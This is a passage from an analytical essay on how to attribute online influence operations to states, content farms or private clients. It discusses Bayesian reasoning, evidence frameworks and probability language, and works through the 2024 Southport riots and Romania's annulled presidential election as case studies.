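A full list of the political networks a platform removed in a year would give a better base rate, but platforms publish only selected cases. An analyst can instead try several priors. With the original likelihoods for both findings, a prior of 5 per cent for state direction and 80 per cent for a farm gives a 27 per cent chance of state direction. Priors of 30 and 55 per cent raise that chance to 72 per cent. If reasonable priors lead to such different answers, the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

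### Copied evidence and missing explanations

Suppose three organisations read the same posts and each report that the pages echo a government. Their reports count as one finding because they rest on the same evidence. An analyst who treats them as three findings, and multiplies by the likelihoods three times, will put the probability of state direction at 57 per cent instead of 26.

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to someone else's. The most important source was data held by platforms, mainly Twitter and Facebook, which did not share the underlying technical records with independent researchers. If four reports blame Russia, three of them may therefore be repeating a conclusion that one platform reached.

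Leaving out an explanation can distort the result just as badly. If the analyst in the example had considered only a state and a content farm, with the same relative priors, the probability of state direction after the two findings would have been 77 per cent instead of 54. All the probability taken from the farm would have gone to the state, even though a private client explains the missing income equally well.

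The example omits sincere volunteers, who fit none of its three explanations. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists citizens and civil-society groups that support a cause, along with governments, political parties, private companies and people seeking money. Suppose volunteers get a prior of 10 per cent, which lowers the farm's from 70 to 60. Suppose also that half of volunteers would echo the government and 90 per cent would show no income. After both findings, the probability of state direction falls to 45 per cent, of a private client to 25 and of a farm to 11, while that of a volunteer rises to 19.

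### Sorting evidence by type

Pamment and Smith proposed a framework that sorts evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as server addresses and domain ownership. Behavioural evidence covers how the accounts act, such as when they post and whom they repost. Contextual evidence covers the content, its political setting and who benefits. Each type can come from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence. A separate legal and ethical assessment covers whether to publish the attribution.

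Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) draws on this scheme, and *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) develops it further. The scheme's main benefit is that readers can see gaps in the evidence at once, such as when a case against a government depends entirely on what the posts were about.

Many reports share a weakness: they analyse narratives without checking who owns the website. In Pamment and Smith's sample, 83 per cent of reports analysed narratives, while only 15 per cent looked up a website's owner. If AI leads more content farms to echo governments, narrative analysis will lose more value than other evidence, even though analysts rely on it most. Pamment and Smith also warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because an operator can make a campaign look like someone else's work.

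Sorted evidence can still be weak. Smith, Pamment and colleagues worked with a Ukrainian government centre to test the framework on real cases in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026). One case was a website publicly associated with Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. The technical evidence included the site's use of a popular Russian registration company, a server shared with about 1,700 other sites and free security certificates. They conceded that many harmless sites have these features but argued that the combination, along with the known association, increased confidence.

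Like any shared feature, the combination is evidence of an influence operation only if it is more common among influence operations than among harmless sites. The association with Prigozhin was much better evidence.

Smith and colleagues' main case was a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. They started with more than 130,000 messages from the second half of 2023 and picked out 86 incidents they considered pro-Kremlin, partly because of the narratives in them. In the final assessment, they then counted the match with Russian state narratives as evidence of Russian involvement. They also listed simultaneous posting as technical evidence and coordinated posting as behavioural evidence, although these are largely the same observation. They still described the types of evidence as independent.

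A stronger finding came from one incident in which 11 accounts posted 19 comments that matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The matches are good evidence that someone supplied the text, but they do not show that the Russian government ran the channel.

Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated", two grades on a ten-point scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyber-attacks. In a state-shaped operation, people outside the government are in control and officials give some support, perhaps only informally. In a state-coordinated one, the government coordinates those outsiders, often in secret. A state-coordinated campaign clearly counts as state-directed, but a state-shaped one may not, and the investigators had no payment records or contracts to narrow the range.

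### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a different method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. The analyst draws a table with the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies.

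In the example, the echo is consistent with all three explanations, and the missing income is inconsistent only with a farm. The method therefore ranks a state and a private client joint first, with no inconsistencies, and the farm last, with one. The ranking is the same under the assumptions about cheap AI content, even though Bayes' rule then makes the farm the most likely explanation, at 50 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the two methods can give different results when the priors are far from equal, as they are here.

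Experiments give little support to the method. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which 50 analysts judged four hypotheses from 12 pieces of evidence. The half who had learned the method were no more accurate than the others, and their judgements were less consistent. However, 80 per cent of the untrained analysts also drew a similar table, so the trial mostly tested the method's other steps.

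Dhami and colleagues then tested the table itself on 161 university students and staff. Compared with those who read plain text, those who saw the standard table were no less prone to confirmation bias (relying on evidence that supports an explanation and neglecting evidence against it). Putting explanations in rows instead of columns did reduce the bias. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no such bias in the first place.

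Dhami and colleagues also note that working through the evidence one row at a time discourages analysts from checking whether two items depend on each other. An analyst could enter the same platform's conclusion in four rows without noticing. The table still helps ensure that the private client and the volunteer each get a column, but counting its marks is a poor way to choose between hypotheses.

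### Words for probability and confidence

Analysts usually express probabilities in words, which readers may interpret very differently. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a case from 1951, when US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

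The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now prescribes seven ranges in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The director reapproved those standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
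| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the 54 per cent in the example is a "roughly even chance" of state direction. The 32 per cent under the assumptions about cheap AI content is "unlikely".

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the assumptions needed to fill gaps. An analyst might estimate a 54 per cent chance from two weak findings or from a hundred good documents that point in different directions, but would have much lower confidence in the first case.

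ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. "LKM probably wrote some articles for paying customers (moderate confidence)" would break that rule. An analyst could instead write, "LKM probably wrote some articles for paying customers. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because nobody has published a contract or an invoice."

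Smith and colleagues mixed a confidence level with a probability when they rated their overall confidence in the Ukrainian case as "High (≥80%)". The figure is also hard to interpret because their own comparison of scales shows that 80 per cent or more counts as "high" on one scale and "very high" on two others. Takedown reports are similarly hard to compare. OpenAI judged that the people behind the Burke institute "very likely" originated in Russia, while Anthropic linked an operation to Emirati officials with "high confidence", and a reader cannot tell from these words which company was surer.

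The American rules have not ended the confusion even among professionals. In a paper written in 2019 and released later, National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently, partly because the standards had never defined them, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also argues that probability and confidence can't be fully separated, since it makes no sense to call an event almost certain while expressing low confidence in that judgement.

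Readers and writers may understand probability words differently even when each word has a fixed range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed an earlier experiment and supported its conclusion that current methods fail to give the writers and readers of intelligence a shared understanding of these words. Printing the percentage range beside the word is an easy precaution.

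### How far analysts agree

No published study seems to have given several analysts the same influence operation and compared their conclusions about who was responsible. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used criteria based on the ODNI standards to judge the reasoning in 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite the training, but ratings averaged across a group had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended using at least three raters and expected real problems to be harder. The study measured agreement about a report's quality, not whether its conclusion was right, but it suggests that a single reviewer is a weak check on an attribution.

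Other studies measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what guessing would produce. If they agree on 90 per cent of items and would agree on 50 per cent by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026), annotators scored about 0.89 on a yes-or-no question about messages, 0.72 when assigning broad narratives and 0.63 when assigning specific ones. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators scored above 0.70 when marking the techniques described in reports on cyber-attacks.

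These people were labelling text in front of them. Deciding whether a ministry or a party paid for that text requires more inference, so analysts may well agree less often on attribution. High agreement would not prove they were right, since analysts can agree because they all read the same platform's report.

### The objection of false precision

A fair objection is that the likelihoods in the example are invented, so 54 per cent looks like a measurement but is only arithmetic on guesses. An analyst who already suspects a government could also choose numbers that confirm the suspicion. Many professionals share the worry. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers, partly because they feared misleading their readers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that vague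 statements of probability are common and deliberate in national security decisions.

An analyst who avoids numbers still makes guesses. Writing that pro-government content "points to" a state means assuming, without telling the reader, that farms seldom produce such content. If the analyst states that assumption as a figure, such as 45 per cent, a colleague who studies farms can object that it should be 80, and both can see how much the difference affects the conclusion.

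Practice with numbers may also make reasoning more consistent. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts probability problems before and after brief instruction. Their later answers were more coherent and closer to Bayes' rule. The second test came immediately after the instruction, so it does not show that the improvement lasted. The problems also had correct answers that the analysts could calculate, while in a real attribution they would have to estimate the likelihoods themselves.

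The objection is a good reason to publish a range. In the example, a fair summary would put the chance of state direction at between 30 and 55 per cent on the stated priors, with low confidence. That may justify further investigation, but not a public accusation. A single figure of 54 per cent could easily end up in a headline without the assumptions behind it.

Strong evidence makes the exact inputs matter much less. Suppose the analyst obtains a genuine progress report that the operator sent to a ministry official. Investigators might find such a document in 30 per cent of state-directed cases, 1 per cent of private-client cases and 0.1 per cent of farm cases. An analyst who had put the probability of state direction at 54 per cent and one who had put it at 32 per cent would both raise it to about 98 per cent. These likelihoods are guesses too, but even if investigators found the document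 in 5 per cent of private-client cases, both analysts would still be above 90 per cent.

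## What wrong attribution costs policy

How sure an analyst needs to be depends on how the answer will be used. A government can wrongly accuse a foreign power over a site run for advertising money, or it can dismiss a foreign intelligence service's work as spam. Two cases from 2024 give some idea of the consequences of such mistakes, though generative AI was not central to either. In Britain a website repeated a rumour from X, and in Romania the argument was mostly about fake accounts, paid influencers and who funded them.

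### Channel3Now and the Southport riots

In July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Channel3Now, a website that posed as an American television channel, gave him a false name, "Ali al-Shakati", and wrote that he was an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The attacker, Axel Rudakubana, came from Cardiff. In the week of riots that followed, crowds targeted mosques and police made more than 400 arrests.

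Suspicion of Russia began with the site's YouTube channel. According to VOA's *How a network of falsehoods helped inflame Britain's anti-immigrant riots* (2024), a British journalist noticed that the channel's earliest videos showed car races in Izhevsk, a city in central Russia. The site appeared to have a Russian past and had published a lie that set Britons against each other, so critics accused it of working for the Kremlin.

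The videos were good evidence that a Russian had once owned the channel, but not that a Russian still did. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, matched them to the social media pages of a Russian racing enthusiast and dated them to 2012 and 2013. The channel then posted nothing for about six years before uploading material about Pakistan, according to the BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots*. A man who called himself Kevin and claimed to speak for the site's management told the BBC that the site had bought the channel from a Russian seller. Kevin may not be who he says he is, but the long gap fits his story. Buyers want old channels because YouTube may already have approved them to earn money.

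The other evidence suggested that the site was a business. It was full of advertisements and published mostly American crime stories, and one of its Facebook pages had two managers in Pakistan and one in the United States. The BBC concluded that it was a commercial operation and found no evidence of a link to the Russian state. VOA also thought the motive was money. The two broadcasters reported different accounts of a young Canadian whose name appeared on some articles. A friend of his passed on a question to the BBC and did not deny his involvement, while the head of his racing team told VOA that someone had probably stolen his identity. Neither account makes a Russian connection more likely.

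Channel3Now probably did not invent the name either. *Channel3Now Website Controller Arrest*, a post on the blog Barth's Notes, compares the wording and punctuation of several early versions and suggests that the claim passed from a British X user to a second X account, then to a Nigerian news aggregator, and then to Channel3Now. The two X posts shared an extra space that the Nigerian site's version lacked. The British user told the BBC that she had seen the name in a since-deleted post, and the blog post acknowledges that both X accounts may have copied an unknown earlier source.

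Pro-Kremlin channels on Telegram did spread the site's false posts. *How Did Foreign Actors Exploit the Recent Riots in the UK?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Russia's part as "parasitic rather than proactive". It points to X accounts that had attacked British support for Ukraine, then began attacking the Labour government, and reposted so often that a person running them could not have slept. It also notes that some of the accounts dated from 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, but this is weaker evidence because many ordinary users also joined that year. Allchorn (2024), in *The UK Riots, Misinformation and Foreign Interference*, reached the same conclusion a month later but relied on RUSI's evidence, so the article is not independent confirmation.

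In Pakistan, some observers suspected India, so people in each country had first suspected their own country's rival. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, mentioned a possible link to the Srivastava Group, an Indian company behind an earlier network of anti-Pakistan fake news sites, but said nobody had proved a direct connection.

That August, Lahore police arrested Farhan Asif, a freelancer who had worked for the site. ITV News had described him as an important figure in a network of such sites, but Kevin had told the BBC that Asif had nothing to do with the Southport story. Asif apparently told police that the false details came from the Nigerian aggregator. A Lahore court discharged him later that month, after investigators found no evidence that he had originated the claim.

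After the arrest, Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist, wrote that the government had blamed "the 'Russians', even me" for the riots, and that "It was a Pakistani." Richard Tice, deputy leader of Reform UK, asked whether the man belonged to the far left. The government had warned that foreign actors were exploiting the unrest, which was a better supported claim than that Russia had started it. But the theory linking Channel3Now to Russia had already spread, and its collapse gave Robinson an easy way to discredit the warning as well. His account left out the British people who had spread the rumour and those who had rioted.

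### What Romania's intelligence files contained

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who wanted to cut aid to Ukraine, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23 per cent of the vote. A poll a few days earlier had put him at 6.2 per cent. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The president at the time had declassified several intelligence files, which strongly influenced the public case for the decision.

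The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* summarises the files' main claims. About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become active two weeks before the vote, and one account had paid influencers $381,000 to promote Georgescu, who said his campaign had cost nothing. One file suggested that a "state actor" might have coordinated the accounts, and another assessment pointed to a skilled marketing firm. The files contained strong hints of Russian involvement but no direct accusation that Russia had tried to swing the election.

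SRI (2024), the domestic intelligence service's file, adds that supporters set up some of Georgescu's Telegram groups in September 2022. This shows preparation, though sincere supporters also start groups early. The interior ministry's file, MAI, is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mass of fake accounts was at work. The ministry had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, the day of the vote, and said that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November. The ministry may have missed earlier activity. But if it was right, much of the suspicious traffic came too late to influence anyone's vote.

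One comparison in the files turned out especially badly. Radio Moldova reported that the files described a TikTok campaign called "Balance and Integrity" as identical to one Russia had run in Ukraine. About 130 accounts took part, posting videos that described an ideal president without naming one.

### The National Liberal Party's money

Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that the National Liberal Party (PNL), a pro-European party with its own candidate in the race, had paid for that campaign. According to Šlerka's *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (2025), the party's PR agency, Kensington Communication, commissioned the work through FameUp, a platform where small influencers sell their services. The original hashtag meant "balance and seriousness", but on FameUp it became "balance and verticality".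 The intelligence service associated the new wording with Georgescu, and hundreds of comments promoting him appeared under the videos.

Kensington denies changing the hashtag and filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. FameUp denies having worked for Georgescu or promoted any candidate. The payer and the main beneficiary are known, but the person who redirected the campaign is not. That person could have been an employee, a supporter of Georgescu or someone acting for Russia.

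Cenusa (2024), in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, wrote that the tax investigation had "exonerated the Kremlin", but it removed only one piece of evidence against Russia, the supposed match with the campaign in Ukraine. The investigation also concerned only a small part of the traffic. The party's campaign drew 2.4 million views, according to Euronews (2024), whereas videos on Georgescu's own account gained 52 million in a single week. The payment also does not show that the party meant to help him, since Kensington's brief had been to encourage people to vote.

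The rest of the online campaign had several sources. Prosecutors charged businessman Bogdan Peșchir with bribing 265 voters, many of them through virtual gifts on TikTok worth about $879,000. TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, and said a seller of fake engagement had run it. Leaked investigation documents traced the computers behind one group of accounts to Turkey and the email addresses to rambler.ru, a Russian service. These addresses are weak evidence of a Russian client, because anyone buying accounts in bulk might use them.

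Influencers also received offers from FA Agency, supposedly a South African firm. *Le Monde* traced it to the Polish branch of a gambling marketing company, which allegedly belonged to a network around a Ukrainian advertising agency. Ernst writes in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that VIGINUM likewise found that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers. Ukraine's government had no obvious reason to help a man who wanted to cut its aid. A contractor's nationality is weak evidence of its client's, and this applies to the Russian email addresses too.

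### The case for Russian involvement

DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) confirmed that people had coordinated the campaign online, but left Russia's role to "further and different analysis". Romanian prosecutors made a much fuller case for Russian involvement in their September 2025 report. According to Green European Journal, they found that online advertising companies had built a Russian-linked network of more than 2,000 Facebook pages, along with clickbait sites, copies of real news sites and some AI-generated content. The network first gathered receptive audiences, then began promoting Georgescu close to the vote.

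A content farm could have done the first part for advertising money, and might have done the second once Georgescu was popular. The timing would help separate the explanations. Operators who switched their pages to him together while he was still an obscure candidate probably had instructions, whereas those who switched during his surge could have been seeking viewers. The scale and the copied news sites make an organised campaign more likely than many separate farms. One can reasonably believe that Russia tried to influence Romanian politics and still doubt that it directed every part of the campaign for Georgescu.

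Voters also had their own reasons for backing Georgescu. Elena Lasconi, who came second, had campaigned against the political class too, and nobody has credited her result to Moscow. Georgescu beat the third-placed candidate by almost four percentage points, or roughly 350,000 of the 9.4 million votes. If the illicit campaign brought him at least that many people who would otherwise have stayed at home, it decided who reached the run-off. That would be about one in six of his voters, which is possible, but neither the court nor the prosecutors have shown that it happened.

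### The trials and the promised report

None of the criminal cases against Georgescu concerns the TikTok campaign. Prosecutors first accused him of instigating a coup attempt that the mercenary Horațiu Potra allegedly led after the annulment, but in September 2025 they sent him to trial for complicity instead. He denies the charge. In March 2026 a judge excluded statements by witnesses who had later become defendants, because using them would have violated their right against self-incrimination, Brussels Signal reported in *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu obtained unlawfully* (2026). The Bucharest Court of Appeal still ruled in April that the trial could begin, according to Dumitrescu's *Court rules to continue coup d’état trial of far-right Romanian politician*. In June the High Court moved Potra from detention to house arrest.

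A second case, over alleged fascist propaganda, has gone to trial. *Court lifts judicial control on Calin Georgescu, clearing him to leave Romania* (Năstase, 2026) reports that a court lifted the restrictions on Georgescu in that case, including a ban on leaving the country, the day after the coup ruling. A verdict in either case would not establish who ran the TikTok accounts or rule out Russian involvement.

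Prosecutors also opened a criminal file on the annulment itself in July 2026, after receiving 600 complaints about it, according to Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*. The file does not yet name a suspect. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's challenge in March 2025, partly because the right he relied on covers elections to legislatures, not presidencies. The court therefore did not decide whether Romania was right to annul the vote.

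Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest who won the rerun in May 2025, promised a detailed public explanation. His office first expected to publish it by the end of January 2026, then by the end of April. In August it widened the subject to two decades of Russian hostile activity (Popescu and Vochin, 2026, *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*). Meanwhile, Dan asserted that Georgescu had "without a doubt" benefited from infrastructure that Russia created. AUR, now in opposition, published its own 432-page report on 23 November.

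Four days later Dan told reporters that the court had annulled the election because of opaque funding and promotion, not Russian influence. Within hours he clarified that he had been speaking strictly about the law (Cistelican, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor*). The court had referred to the opaque use of digital technology by a state or non-state operator, and its decision did not depend on which. He added that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election.

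Dan's legal point is sound. A court can annul a vote over hidden funding without knowing who supplied the money, and the much-quoted passage in which the judges describe "numerous irregularities" does not name a country. But Romanian officials had spent two years defending the decision mainly by talking about Russia, so many people heard the clarification as a retreat. Cristi Danileț, a former judge, accused Dan of deepening the confusion (Tescan, 2026, *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale*). On 3 December Dan said the report would set out Georgescu's connections with Russia, but by 5 December he had still not published it.

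### When officials blame a state too soon

Nobody has shown that Romania was wrong to suspect Russia, but the case does show the harm an accusation can do when it is made before there is enough public evidence to support it.

The first harm is to institutions. In a poll shortly after the annulment, 62 per cent of Romanians called it a bad decision. Between July 2025 and January 2026, trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35 per cent to about 28 per cent, and a separate poll that January found Georgescu to be the country's most trusted politician, at 36 per cent. AUR, which called the annulment a "state coup", led voting intentions with around 38 per cent. The annulment alone cannot explain these figures, since the government was also raising taxes and cutting spending. Still, each missed deadline for Dan's report gave AUR more time to promote its own account.

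Officials who blame a foreign state may also stop listening to their own citizens. Political scientists and foundation staff who spoke to the Green European Journal attributed much of Georgescu's support to inequality, insecurity and distrust of the old parties. Removing a Russian network would not solve those problems. American lobby groups similarly blamed China for opposition to data centres. The best evidence came from OpenAI, which had its own commercial stake in the issue.

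Diplomatic damage is harder to document. Romania's allies in the EU and NATO had to respond to its claims before anyone outside the government could test them. If the claims prove unfounded, the allies may be slower to believe the next warning, which would do the most harm if that warning were correct. A false accusation can also provoke retaliation, although neither case here is an example. In the Southport case, Russia's embassy in London only said that Russia did not interfere in other countries' affairs.

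An accusation also gives the accused state publicity. On 24 November 2026 the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, ran an article titled *В Румынии не нашли доказательств вмешательства России в выборы 2024 года* ("No evidence found in Romania of Russian interference in the 2024 election"). The article's evidence was a statement by a member of parliament from Romania's AUR party. An accusation can help Russia even when people believe it, because it suggests that Russia can choose another country's president with a few thousand fake accounts.

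### When a state campaign passes for spam

Mistaking a state campaign for a profit-driven content farm attracts less attention than the reverse, because no one announces a campaign they failed to recognize. A platform that finds a group of clickbait pages may delete them for spam and investigate no further. If a government paid for the pages, it still has the contractor, the budget and whatever the staff learned about the audience. It can order new pages the same week, and other countries get no warning.

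If the Romanian prosecutors are right, the network they describe spent years looking like ordinary clickbait before it turned to the election. A moderator who removed one of its pages as spam in 2022 would have judged that page correctly on the evidence available. But stopping there, without checking who else used the same advertising accounts or saving the records for a later investigator, would have been a mistake.

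Saving the records is an easy precaution against both errors. In December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to keep data relating to elections in EU countries until the end of March 2025. The order did not require anyone to decide whether Russia, a party or a businessman had paid for the campaign. The Commission's wider investigation of TikTok was still open in 2026.

### Matching the response to the cause

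Each response rests on a different claim, so investigators do not always need to identify a state before acting.

| Response | What someone must establish | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and diplomacy | A state directed or paid for the work | State campaigns and their contractors | The operator may carry on from home |
| Election-finance law | Someone hid or broke the rules on campaign money | Parties, donors and firms within the country | Courts usually act after the vote |
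| Foreign-agent law | Someone worked for a foreign principal without declaring it | Local intermediaries | Hard to enforce against people abroad |
| Cutting off advertising and payments | The pages broke the rules for earning money | Content farms | Little effect on an operator with a sponsor |
| Removing fake accounts | The accounts are fake or coordinated | All of them, for a time | Replacements are cheap |

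Sanctions can freeze money, restrict travel and warn banks and hosting companies not to deal with a contractor, but they have a poor record of stopping operations. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind Doppelgänger, in July 2023, and the US Justice Department was still seizing the operation's domains more than a year later. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation linked to CopyCop, on 31 December 2024, and four weeks later CopyCop's operator registered 35 new fake American news sites.

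Sanctions may have slowed these operations, but nobody can observe how fast they would have grown otherwise. A government should still not expect sanctions alone to end a campaign whose staff and funding are in Russia, and it would make no sense to impose them on a man in Lahore who sells advertising.

**Election-finance and foreign-agent law.** Romania's tax authority traced the National Liberal Party's money within a month of the first round, which analysis of hashtags had not done. It could do this because a party and its agency have to keep accounts. Peșchir's money was harder to follow because TikTok users can send creators virtual gifts without being publicly identified. Users buy the gifts, and creators convert them into cash after TikTok takes 50 to 70 per cent. Prosecutors still identified 265 recipients, partly from transfers through the payment app Revolut and messages on Peșchir's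 phone.

The arrest came in March 2025, four months after the vote, so the law could punish and perhaps deter, but not prevent. Earlier disclosure would help more. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025) found that Meta and Google gave reasonably good access to information about political advertising, but TikTok did not. It also warned that nobody could realistically monitor everything candidates and their supporters post, or easily tell how much of it was legal.

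Foreign-agent laws are narrower. They can be used against a local agency that hides a foreign client, if investigators can show who the client is. Britain went further by making foreign interference a crime in its National Security Act of 2023. Neither approach would have done much about Channel3Now, which had no known foreign principal and whose staff were mostly abroad. Such laws can also be abused. Russia has used its foreign-agent law against independent journalists and charities, which is a good reason to require evidence of foreign direction or payment, not just similar opinions.

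Cutting off a content farm's advertising and payments removes its reason to publish, but how much a platform can cut off depends on where the money comes from. The BBC cited estimates from X users of $10 to $20 per million views, so a post with three million views would earn at most $60. Channel3Now also ran advertisements on its own website, which X could not switch off.

Against a content farm, blocking the person who collects the money makes more sense than blocking pages one at a time. Caleb Chan, who ran the "ghost creator" channels on YouTube, replaced the ones he lost. If YouTube had barred whoever received the revenue, new channels would have been worth much less. An operator could still collect through a friend or a new company, and no published experiment has measured how many operators give up when they are barred from payment. The same measure would have had little effect on the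 Company, Wagner's former influence branch, which received its budget in cash.

Removing fake accounts is the fastest response and does not require identifying the sponsor. TikTok needed only to establish that 27,217 accounts were fake and worked together before deleting them, without settling the argument about Russia. However, it deleted them in December, after the first round. Between September and December it also blocked or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes in Romania. The following spring, Šlerka's newsroom bought 1,000 likes for a cat video for less than three euros, and they arrived within ten minutes.

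At the prices Šlerka found, an operator could replace the deleted accounts' 70,800 followers for about €1,200. Replacing accounts that can write comments may cost more, but probably not enough to deter a party or a government. Removing the accounts had not put sellers of fake engagement out of business. Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* reported that, before the May 2025 rerun, fake accounts were boosting candidates from rival camps, including AUR's George Simion and the governing parties' Crin Antonescu.

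Channel3Now had recovered from a similar loss. It had called itself Fox3 Now, Fox5 Now and Fox7 Now until an arbitration panel gave the matching web addresses to the American broadcaster Fox in August 2023. The site was publishing as Channel3Now by September. After Southport it lost its YouTube channel and nearly all its Facebook pages, but it kept its X accounts, and a Facebook page that shared only its stories stayed online. Removal is still worth doing, though more to delay an operator than to stop it permanently. It is particularly useful in the last days of a campaign, when an operator has no time to rebuild.

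### How sure to be before acting

Suppose that p is the probability that a state directed an operation. Acting is a mistake if no state did, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of acting wrongly. Holding back is a mistake if a state did, so its expected cost is p × the cost of wrongly failing to act. The two are equal when

p = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

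Above that probability, acting is the better choice. The costs can be in any unit, because only their ratio matters.

If a false public accusation against a foreign government would do 9 units of damage and wrongly staying silent would do 3, the threshold for accusing is 9 / (9 + 3), or 75 per cent. Quietly sharing indicators, such as web addresses and advertising identifiers, with platforms and allied governments does far less harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is 1 unit and the harm of wrongly withholding the indicators is 3, the threshold for sharing is 25 per cent. An analyst who puts the probability of state direction at between 30 and 55 per cent should therefore share the indicators but make no accusation. A minister told only that state direction is "likely" could not tell whether the threshold for accusing had been met, because the American scale uses that word for probabilities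 both above and below 75 per cent.

Harm from failing to act should count only if acting would have prevented it. If a public accusation would avert only half of the 3 units of harm, silence counts for 1.5 units and the threshold rises to 9 / 10.5, about 86 per cent. The poor record of sanctions is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence before imposing them. Officials sometimes wrongly take that record to mean that little is at stake.

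An approaching election lowers the threshold for an accusation only if it raises the harm from silence proportionally more than the harm from a false accusation. If only the harm from silence triples, to 9, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and officials may feel justified in acting on evidence that they would have rejected a month earlier. But a false accusation just before a vote also does more damage. If that harm triples as well, to 27, the threshold returns to 75 per cent.

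The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, treats annulling an election as a last resort and expects clear evidence that irregularities affected the result, so identifying a campaign's sponsor is not enough. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that an illegal campaign took place and think that, if it did, there is a 50 per cent chance it changed who reached the run-off. The probability that both are true is 45 per cent. Being certain that Russia was responsible would not by itself raise either figure, which is why two years of argument about Russia have done so little to settle whether the annulment was justified.

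The estimates of harm in these examples are invented, and in practice people will disagree about them. The harm also falls on different people. An intelligence chief who misses a foreign operation may lose his job, while a mistaken annulment mostly harms voters, so he has a personal reason to rate silence as the worse error. Governments could reduce that temptation by agreeing on the estimates and thresholds before an election, when nobody yet knows which candidate a suspicious network will support.
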